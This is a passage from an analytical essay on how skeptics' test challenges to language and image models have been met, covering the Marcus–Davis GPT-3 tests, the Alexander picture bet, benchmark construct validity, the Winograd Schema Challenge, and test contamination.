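A strict reader could still raise two doubts. GPT-4 could take images as input, so it may not count as a machine trained purely from text. The interview had also described the example in words, which a later model could have seen in training. Other tests help with both doubts. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025), a paper in Spanish, gave GPT-4 a longer story in which someone puts an ice cube in a glass of water, carries the glass to the living room inside a box, empties the glass onto the floor, and takes the box and the empty glass to the kitchen. GPT-4 said the ice was on the living-room floor and would probably have melted 20 minutes later. This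 is harder than the table example, because the ice stops moving with its container halfway through.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid world written out as text. GPT-3 could then use direction words that were not among the examples. It could still do so when the researchers rotated the world, but not when they scrambled the link between words and directions. So GPT-3 had picked up some of the structure of space from text.

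LeCun did not give up the general claim. In an essay with Jake Browning, he argued that language models could not come close to human intelligence however long they were trained, according to The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*. By March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he was comparing amounts of data. A typical model trained on about 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In that time the optic nerve, at roughly 20 megabytes per second, has carried about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much. Asked whether one could build a deep model of the world by predicting words, LeCun answered "most probably no". Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. The objection has force, because the number of raw bytes does not show how much of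 what a child sees is new or useful.

Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 LeCun still regarded the approach as essentially a dead end. He called the industry's expectation that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to pursue a different approach.

On the literal reading, LeCun lost the table challenge, and the loss damages his argument more than the dry cleaner's questions damaged Marcus's. Marcus offered his questions as samples of a weakness, whereas LeCun offered the table as a fact that a machine could not get from text. The correct answers therefore count against his reason as well as his example, because either text does contain such facts or a model can work them out from what text contains. His wider claim about human-level intelligence could still be true, since it never depended on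 this one fact. Simple questions about where things end up when someone moves them no longer seriously challenge leading models.

### New counterexamples and a fair retest

Skeptics may still have new examples after AI systems solve their old ones. In spring 2022, many people were excited to find that GPT-3 did better on some reasoning problems if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Davis tried this on a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's output gave the answer as nine months, the time it would take for a new cow to be born. According to Marcus, this was Davis's first attempt.

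Researchers kept finding new failures. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus welcomed a 2025 paper as support for an argument he had made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists several more failures. Some models could name a celebrity's parent but not the celebrity when given the parent. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. But GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so these failures need retesting too.

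Finding out whether the supply of failures is shrinking would require measuring how hard a skeptic must search for them. Alexander's fourth step implies that the search gets harder, since each new set of tasks is "slightly less trivial". Marcus conceded in 2022 that GPT-4 might make "fewer absolute howlers per attempt" and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. But he only offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find lots of failures within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same. A bet on the number of failures per hundred attempts might have revealed a disagreement.

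A fair retest would start with the full original set of questions, including those the old version got right. This was feasible in 2022, because Marcus and Davis had published all of their roughly 150 GPT-3 examples. Both versions would answer each question several times, and the person marking the answers would not know which version had written them.

The retest would also need new questions of the same kind, written after the developers had finished the newer version. Marcus and Davis had already sorted their examples under headings such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, which could define "the same kind". If a system improved on the old questions but not on the new ones, it would probably have learned those particular answers. Improvement on both would be good evidence that it had become better at that kind of question. Davis reran the old set and Alexander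 tried some similar questions, but neither did both. Because companies withdraw old models, whoever publishes a challenge should save several answers to every question at the time, including the correct ones.

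## The view that a challenge is only a sample of an ability

Rerunning old questions shows whether a system has improved at those questions. Many skeptics reply that they meant the questions only as samples of a wider ability, such as common sense, much as a teacher picks a few sums for an arithmetic exam. On this view, a skeptic who sets a new task after a system passes the old one is taking another sample of the same ability.

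### Probes of a hypothesis

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker wrote an essay on whether Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis would be moving the goalposts if they kept finding new blunders in new models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it with his own reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether making such models bigger is the way to build better AI.

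On the scientific question, Pinker saw the Marcus–Davis examples as probes of the hypothesis that human language works like GPT-3, not as "benchmarks or long bets that they have to rest their case on". He argued that it makes no sense to fix a single test for an empirical question once and for all, because scientists need sharper tests as they learn more.

The blunders were only part of Pinker's evidence. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, which he put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, whereas GPT-3 learned with no social setting. A half-trained GPT also produces nothing like baby talk. These differences would remain even if a later model stopped making silly mistakes. Pinker doubted that scaling would eliminate the mistakes, but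 he could consistently say that even if it did, it would not show that people's language works like a GPT.

This is a good defence of probing as a way to study the mind, but it covers only part of the dispute. Marcus also makes the engineering claim that models of this kind will stay unreliable unless developers add other mechanisms. Pinker himself noted that a machine can match a natural system while working differently, as airplanes do. If the question is what the machine can do, baby talk is irrelevant, and the skeptic has to rely mostly on the failures.

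Marcus therefore wrote, in his June 2022 reply to Scott Alexander, that the real question was "the replicability of the general phenomena", and that it did not matter whether the specific strings he and Davis had typed in would fail again. He could point to researchers at the company AI21, who had found similar errors, many of them about time, and to two other testers of DALL-E 2, who had run into the troubles he and Davis had reported. New examples from independent testers are the right evidence for a claim like his. But people who look for failures tend to publish the ones they find, which can make a weakness look more common than it is.

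### What the 2020 tests of GPT-3 could show

The Marcus–Davis tests are an unusually well-documented case of this kind of sampling. OpenAI put off Marcus and Davis's requests for access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them in August 2020. *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, printed six failures, one for each category: biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs.

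Marcus and Davis (2020) posted the full list online as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. It has 157 runs under nine headings but only about 80 distinct prompts, because Summers-Stay ran most of them twice, once with some randomness and once with none, so that GPT-3 always gave the continuation to which it assigned the highest probability. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

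Marcus and Davis warned that the numbers, which work out to a success rate of 45%, were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them on AI Dungeon, a game powered by some version of GPT-3, and had thrown away the ones it answered reasonably without keeping a record. Their marking could also be strict. They failed a story in which a diner without a spoon asks a neighbor to share one, on the grounds that nobody does this in a restaurant.

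The tests could therefore show that GPT-3 made mistakes in many areas of everyday reasoning and what those mistakes looked like, but not how often it failed on ordinary questions or in which area it was weakest. Davis acknowledged a similar limit in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), a later batch he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure". He had left out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 got right.

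A printed failure also did not show that GPT-3 was unable to answer the question. According to the full list, GPT-3 had succeeded on the other run of two of the article's six prompts. In the other dinner-party run, the host had to take the wide table apart instead of sawing the door in half. In the other lemonade run, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted. Alexander counted both prompts among the newer version's four clear successes in 2022, but the old model had already produced acceptable answers to them, so both sides had read too much into single runs.

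The MIT Technology Review article did answer a related objection, that GPT-3 could often solve these problems if someone reworded them. For example, GPT-3 correctly called a mixture of cranberry and grape juice safe when the prompt included a preamble about dangerous mixtures and gave it two options to choose from. The article replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Even an accidental blank space at the end of a prompt could matter: GPT-3 got one arithmetic prompt wrong with the space and did much better without it. This argument is about reliability, so finding one good wording doesn't refute it. Marcus made the same complaint about pictures in *Image generation* in June 2025, which is some evidence that his standard on this point hasn't changed.

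In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reported that when Davis reran the whole set, the newer version succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts. Some answers had got worse, including one to a simple sum. If there are six frogs on a log, two leave and three join, seven remain. GPT-3 gave that answer in 2020, but in 2022 it answered five.

Davis and Marcus concluded that there had been only a slight improvement on a strict marking scale. But in 2020 they had "firmly" discouraged researchers from using this collection to measure progress, and it has too few prompts to do so reliably. The five-point rise has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, even if one treats every run as independent, so the true change could have been anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement.

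### Marcus's reply to the picture bet

Alexander began his July 2025 victory post on Astral Codex Ten by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". The bet's terms required much less than mastery. Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet, but the next day he called the larger claim a motte and bailey, meaning that Alexander had defended a modest claim and then acted as if he had established a bolder one. Marcus had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it "stupid", reasoning that developers can build training data for any known problem without finding a general solution.

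Marcus also presented new failures. He asked GPT-4o, which had won the bet, to draw five figures lined up on a stage: someone with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, and that it had correctly drawn a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee and a red basketball rested on it. But in less than an hour he had found half a dozen clear counterexamples, "evident even to a teenager".

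In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts about as difficult as those in the bet, and that his original post had already dealt with Marcus's remaining objections. That post had also reported that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. Alexander and Marcus therefore largely agreed about what GPT-4o could do, but disagreed about why it sometimes failed.

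Marcus thought the system did better on prompts people had discussed in public than on new ones. His stage prompt was new, but it was also much more crowded than anything in the bet, and crowding alone could explain the result. Suppose a model gets each detail of a scene right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would get a scene with five details entirely right 59% of the time, and a scene with 15 details only 21% of the time. Real details are not independent, and a missing arm is probably harder to draw than a red ball. Still, a model with one fixed level of skill could pass the bet's prompts and fail Marcus's. The frisbee picture fits the crowding explanation better than Marcus's, if its prompt was new.

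Alexander compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admitted on Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't prove this, and he expected the problem to go away once AI could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

Some failures on very short prompts are hard to reconcile with his explanation. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeated 17 of his older picture tests on the day of Alexander's post. ChatGPT had up to three tries at each, and Davis told it what was wrong after each bad one. Asked for an airplane with eagle's wings, it drew both kinds of wings, and did so again after he asked for eagle's wings *instead of* airplane wings. That picture has too few parts to overload memory. Perhaps the model had been trained on so many pictures of ordinary airplanes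 that it could not leave the usual wings off.

Davis's results also show how quickly the failures were disappearing. ChatGPT failed 11 of the 17 prompts in November 2024, but only four of those 11 eight months later. One of the four was for a coffee cup with many holes. Davis rejected the result because the coffee would have run out, so the prompt tested physical sense more than the ability to follow a description. ChatGPT also failed a new prompt he added, for a bicycle with both pedals visible.

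### When no success would count

The skeptics' inference is sound, because five pictures are a small sample of what someone might ask a model to draw. Marcus also cited the psychologist John R. Anderson's point from the 1970s that different mechanisms can produce the same answer, so a single output is weak evidence of how a mind or a machine arrived at it.

If every pass leads only to another sample, "it still lacks the ability" is compatible with any result and so predicts nothing. Aaronson pressed this point in a June 2022 message to Marcus, which Marcus quoted in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* Aaronson wrote that the most important thing Marcus could do was to name tasks that GPT-3 did poorly and that GPT-10 would also do poorly "if no new ideas are added".

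Marcus answered that he would post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was just like GPT-3, only bigger, and could read whole novels, watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters. This is a real commitment, but it is awkwardly worded. GPT-3 took in only text, so any model that can watch a movie differs from GPT-3 in more than size, and Marcus's condition might never be met.

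He also complained that Alexander had described him as treating the failures as proof, when he had offered them as evidence. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, while Alexander put it at 60%. Aaronson was struck by how much closer the two men were in their probabilities than in their rhetoric.

Aaronson and Pinker debated whether anyone could say what the skeptics were waiting for. Pinker considered general intelligence a meaningless idea because nobody had specified what it would consist of. Aaronson admitted that he had no definition, but he described an AI that he thought nearly everyone would call superintelligent. It would say whatever Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours. He argued that people would recognize such an AI if they saw it, so whether anyone can build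 it is an engineering question on which the evidence will improve. He said that by the end of the decade they would know much more about whether larger models could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves or find original mathematical proofs.

Pinker replied that AI was not heading towards a copy of Einstein, and that Einstein himself was "no Einstein" in many areas. He added that extra speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially and experiments take time. Aaronson answered that his simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts, and that he had added the speed only afterwards.

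The example of the fast Einstein shows that a skeptic can say what would change their mind without first defining intelligence. It does not refute Pinker's argument about probes, which concerned how people's minds work. By August 2026, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs for open mathematical questions, which settled one item on Aaronson's list.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander raised a different problem with inferring a missing ability from a silly mistake. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a model of the world. One child is a tiny sample, but the question is a good one, because people don't usually conclude from a child's wrong answers that a whole mechanism is absent. Marcus replied to a related part of the essay, on adults' reasoning errors, that nobody should aim to copy human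 weaknesses. That is reasonable as a goal for AI, but it doesn't settle what a given error shows about an ability.

Skeptics can also make their position testable by predicting which kinds of task will stay hard, and why. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) traced failures of composition in image models partly to a near-total lack of explicit negations in the training data, and argued that scaling up alone could not close the gap. If so, prompts containing "no" or "without" should remain hard for bigger models of the same design. Davis's tests provide a little evidence against this. When asked for a violin with no bridge, ChatGPT drew the bridge three times in November 2024 but left it out on the first try in July 2025. A proper test would need a few hundred new prompts of that type.

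### How easy is "easy"?

Marcus ended his July 2025 post with an open letter to Alexander that made the kind of prediction Aaronson had wanted. He wrote that such failures would "still be easy to find" at the end of 2027 because of the inherent limits of large language models, and that they would be much harder to find once AI reached general intelligence. This prediction lets him use new examples every time but could still be proved wrong.

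Alexander had made a roughly opposite forecast in 2022, giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and might for example beat a ten-year-old. Both forecasts could come true, because their dates differ by two years and one is mainly about pictures.

To test Marcus's prediction, someone would have to decide what "easy" means. He gives three clues in his letter: less than an hour, half a dozen failures, and errors that a teenager can see. The time limit is the weakest, because the number of failures found in an hour depends on who is searching. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a person who tries 60 in an hour will find fewer than one failure on average, while a program that tries 600 will find about six. Marcus and Davis also have years of practice at finding failures. The number of failures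 per hundred prompts would be a better measure, provided the tester reports every attempt.

That number still depends on how many details the prompts contain, since a tester can produce more failures by adding details. The test would therefore also have to limit them. Li et al. (2026), in *Easier Painting than Thinking*, show one way to count them. They wrote 1,080 prompts and a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each, with about 13,500 questions in all, or 12 to 13 per prompt. They tested 38 image models and found that composition was still limited in complex scenes.

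The reference to a teenager may turn out to matter most. In April 2026 Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, tested a newer version on a taller-than-average tandem bicycle with a rack and panniers. He chose it because labeled pictures of ordinary bicycles are all over the internet. The image showed a rear derailleur (the part that shifts the chain between gears) stuffed into the back wheel and a "rear brake" that was part of the rack. Marcus thought anyone who knew bicycles would see many problems at once, but he conceded that "the average human couldn't complete this task, either".

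This is a harder standard than avoiding errors "evident even to a teenager". He may still have had easier examples, and a teenager might well notice the handlebar that he described as saddle-shaped. But if only a bicycle mechanic can see what is wrong at the end of 2027, the counterexamples will no longer be easy in the sense he meant in 2025, however quickly he can produce them.

A test could also use only tasks that people find simple. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. It has 544 elementary prompts in text and pictures, such as counting blocks, arranged in 136 families of one question and three variations. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time in 92.4% of cases. If that means about 8% of the families contained an error, a tester working through similar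 questions would need about 13 families, or some 50 prompts, to find an error. Finding six would take about 300 prompts, or five hours at one prompt a minute.

Someone who knows where models are weak would be faster. The exam also asks models to answer questions, while Marcus's counterexamples were drawings. A test of his prediction would need its own prompts, written without trying them on the model first, or it would have the same flaw as the 2020 count.

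## The view that a badly specified test supports neither side

A sample of questions provides evidence about an ability only if answering them depends on that ability. Researchers who study measurement argue that for many AI tests nobody has established this, so a skeptic and a proponent often cannot settle what a result means for the ability they disagree about. The verdict on whether a challenge was met as worded can still stand. For example, Vitor lost the picture bet regardless of what the five prompts measured. These researchers question the inference from such a result to a claim about compositionality or common sense.

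### What a valid test requires

Social scientists call an ability such as reasoning a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that nobody can measure a construct directly, the way they can measure height. A tester has to choose tasks and infer the ability from the scores, and the inference is only as good as the test's construct validity.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, as a simple example in *Measuring what Matters*. GSM8K's creators describe it as useful for probing reasoning, but a correct answer also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model could reason correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake, which is why the creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but they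 want a clearer argument from anyone who treats success on "math problems" as evidence of "logical reasoning". Without that argument, two people who agree that a model scored 95% still can't settle whether it can reason.

One way to check a test's validity is to compare it with other tests. Scores on two math tests should agree with each other, and they should agree less with scores on tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks. Model rankings agreed as strongly between benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks with the same label. The labels may mean little, or models that are better at one thing may usually be better at everything, which would produce the same pattern even if every test were valid. In either case, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning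 in particular.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing held between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

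| Defect | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | about 37% |
| All questions from data that was simply easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Some questions from such data | a further 27.0% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |
| No evidence or argument for validity | 46.6% |

Test questions that are easy to obtain can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a math exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

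The percentages are rough because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the review, that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading" because they lack validity or evidence for it. This goes too far, because a benchmark may be good even if the article describing it offers no argument for it. But anyone who cites such a benchmark in a dispute has to supply that argument.

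### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Some designers argued carefully that their test was valid and were still wrong. In 2010 Hector Levesque, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The name refers to Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. In the best-known example, from the 2012 paper *The Winograd Schema Challenge* by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, the machine must decide what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "small" replaces "big".

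A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, almost identical but with opposite answers. The program is given one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. A trick such as always choosing the nearer noun works for exactly one sentence of each pair, so on average it scores 50%. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, they rejected a pair about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going "so fast". A program could solve that one by associating racecars with speed.

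"The Winograd Schema Challenge" concludes that doing better than guessing requires working out what is going on in the sentence. Its strongest claim is that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense, but it prefers the weaker claim that such a system is behaving in a way that we "would say shows thinking in people". The paper is less clear about which methods are acceptable. If statistics gathered from large amounts of text work better than explicit knowledge, "so be it", but a system that uses statistics alone would not conform to "the spirit of the test", so either side of a later dispute about language models could quote the paper.

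The only Winograd Schema Challenge competition took place in July 2016, with a $25,000 prize. To win, a system had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds and come within five points of human performance. Six systems from four teams entered the first round, which had 60 pronoun questions, mostly from published texts. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best score was 48%, or 58% once they had corrected a punctuation problem in the input. No system qualified for the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas.

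Three years later, scores were close to human level. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his collaborators reached 72.5% on the standard public collection of 273 sentences in May 2019. By November another team had reached 90.1%.

Nobody held the contest again, so there was no official verdict. A score of 90.1% just clears the prize threshold, though people score about 95%. The sentences were public, so models may have seen them in training. But on a version called WNLI, whose test sentences came from an unpublished collection, one team scored 89.0% in June 2019, and later models came close to human performance. Machines therefore soon met the challenge on any reasonable reading of its terms. Researchers had meanwhile built a harder successor, WinoGrande, on which people scored 94% and the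 first model 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

### What passing had shown

Kocijan's co-authors included Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, and Gary Marcus. They accepted that systems had largely overcome the test. They wrote that it had met its aims of being easy for people and easy to evaluate, but not its third aim of being an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to use it as well. The collection also covered only part of common sense. Just one schema dealt with what people know about other people's beliefs, and there was hardly anything on crafts or farming.

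In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested directly for shortcuts in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, after training it on WinoGrande. It answered 89.7% of the Winograd sentences correctly (244 of 272), but got both sentences right in only 79.4% of the pairs (108 of 136). Each of the 28 failed pairs contained exactly one error, because the model picked the same noun both times although the changed word should have changed its answer. A model that made its errors at random would also get about 80% of the pairs right, so the drop is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

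Another of their tests removed the two nouns from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still offered the model the trophy and the suitcase as answers. The model got 40% of pairs right, against 25% by chance. Elazar and colleagues took this as a sign of unintended clues. But a person could also guess that the trophy is what doesn't fit, so some of that 40% may reflect common sense. When they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, the model got 34% of pairs right. That score fell to 25% after they left out sentences that other researchers had flagged as solvable by association. Leaving those out barely changed the model's score on complete sentences, which suggests that simple associations explain little of that score.

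Their strongest evidence is that, without special training on such sentences, none of the models they tried did better than chance on WinoGrande pairs. The best model got 57.6% of the original Winograd pairs right, but Elazar and colleagues trusted WinoGrande more because it contained fewer clues. They admitted that some of its sentences were unnatural, which may have lowered the models' scores. The results give good reason to think the high scores overstated the models' common sense, but they do not show that the models had none.

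### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate the difference with two students. One cheats and passes without knowing the material, while the other knows it but fails because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect that a language model is like the cheat but rarely consider that it might be like the nervous student.

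The Winograd story may contain an example of each. A model that picks a noun by word association resembles the cheat. But in 2018, systems built on the language model BERT did no better on WNLI than always giving the most common answer. In WNLI, the system had to say whether a statement such as "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from the original sentence, rather than choose a noun. Every approach to WNLI that Kocijan and colleagues describe first turned the question back into a choice between nouns, so the format may have partly caused the earlier failure.

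Asking a model direct questions can also understate what it knows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured which sentence the models assigned a higher probability. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes the same point about tests of whether a model can track someone's false belief. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign the right ending a higher probability.

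A test result can also depend on how much computation the model uses. In one WinoGrande sentence, someone had to get larger jars because the glow sticks were too big. An experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers favored the wrong answer, "jars," after a few repetitions and the right one, "glow sticks," after more, with no retraining. A skeptic who tested it only at the lower setting would have recorded a failure that more processing could fix.

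### Equal conditions for people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers should compare people and machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults with infants. Babies drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface.

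Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, an image classifier confidently labeled a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle". A person would never describe it that way, but the classifier had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants agreed with the machine more often than they would have by chance.

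Unequal conditions have also distorted comparisons of people's and models' language abilities. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

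An unfair condition is harder to identify when the extra demand is part of the puzzle. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat people at letter analogies, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting letter positions, which the models did badly without running code. A skeptic can object that people have to keep track of positions too, and that this reply could excuse any failure. But a researcher can test the excuse by measuring the model's counting separately, or by letting it run code and seeing whether the failure disappears.

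Some failures remain after such checks. Firestone cites a study of nine image-recognition networks that had to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that this was probably a real difference in ability, at least for networks of that design.

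Researchers also need to check the human side of a comparison. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 21 people tried the candidate questions for that contest and gave the intended answer 91% of the time. The organizers then picked questions on which people agreed very reliably. This was sensible, because a pronoun that confuses people has no clear right answer, but it also raised the human score that machines had to approach.

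### How each side replies

Proponents can answer that useful performance matters whatever the test measures. Levesque and his co-authors wrote that "getting the behaviour right" was the main concern. A program that translates the trophy sentence into French must identify what "it" refers to, because the two nouns have different genders in French, and the reader doesn't care how the program does this. Millière and Rathkopf partly support this reply. They argue that a machine with a general method for addition is competent at addition even if people use a different method, but that a table of memorized sums is not enough, because it fails on new ones.

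The reply still needs evidence that success on a test carries over to new cases and real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. A claim that a benchmark predicts usefulness is also a claim about validity, though easier to check than a claim about common sense.

Skeptics can answer that they questioned the test's validity from the start, and some of them can prove it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that did not solve the problem of understanding. That April the language researcher Ed Hovy said a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the challenge. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should have to explain their answers. All of them spoke years before any system succeeded,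 so they were not changing their standard after the fact.

The designers cannot use this defence, because they had argued that the test was valid. They admit that their arguments "were not solid enough". They did not require explanations because they saw no clear way to mark them, and they suspect that requiring them would only have started a dispute about the marking.

Rejecting the test also makes the poor 2016 scores weaker evidence that machines lacked common sense. Those scores were already imperfect evidence, because unexpected punctuation in the input lowered the best entry's score by ten percentage points.

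## Whether the system had already seen the test

The Winograd sentences had been public for years when language models began to score well on them, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. This objection is separate from the one about validity, because even an excellent exam can't measure what a student knows if the student has read the answer key.

### How test material reaches a system

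Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where researchers also publish most benchmarks. The simplest form of contamination is a word-for-word copy of the questions in the training data, perhaps with the answers. A translation, a paraphrase or a worked solution on a forum can help a model just as much, and someone who searches the data for the original wording will miss it.

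Skeptics can also spoil their own tests by writing about them. Marcus and Davis published GPT-3's mistakes in 2020 and explained what was wrong with many of the answers, so any developer who collected web pages after that could have collected the explanations too.

A developer may even set out to repair a weakness that critics have made famous. Marcus raised this possibility after the picture bet, noting that companies have "large armies of subcontractors" who can produce extra training examples. He gave no evidence that OpenAI had done this for Alexander's five prompts. If it had, the significance of the result would depend on how varied the examples were. A model trained on thousands of pictures of foxes in lipstick has probably learned only about foxes in lipstick, but one trained on thousands of pictures of different things in unlikely arrangements may have learned to follow descriptions,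 which is the purpose of training.

A system with web search can also find an answer during the test itself, even if its training data was clean.

Outsiders can seldom prove or rule out any of this, because the leading companies do not publish their training data. The companies can search it themselves, but a search finds only text that resembles the test. Keeping a test private helps, but its owner must trust everyone who handles it, including the AI companies, which receive the questions whenever somebody tries them on a commercial model. Researchers therefore mostly have to infer contamination from how a system behaves.

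### New questions, altered questions and dates

The most direct method is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Researchers had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models, and matched the two sets on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems (an earlier version of the paper gave 13). The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

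The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in their scores, as one would expect if they had memorized some of the text. But this explained only about a third of the variation between models, so memorization may not be the only cause. A developer who tries several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best GSM8K score could also produce a gap, even if the model had never seen the questions.

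Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A model that has only memorized an answer should fail when the numbers change. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

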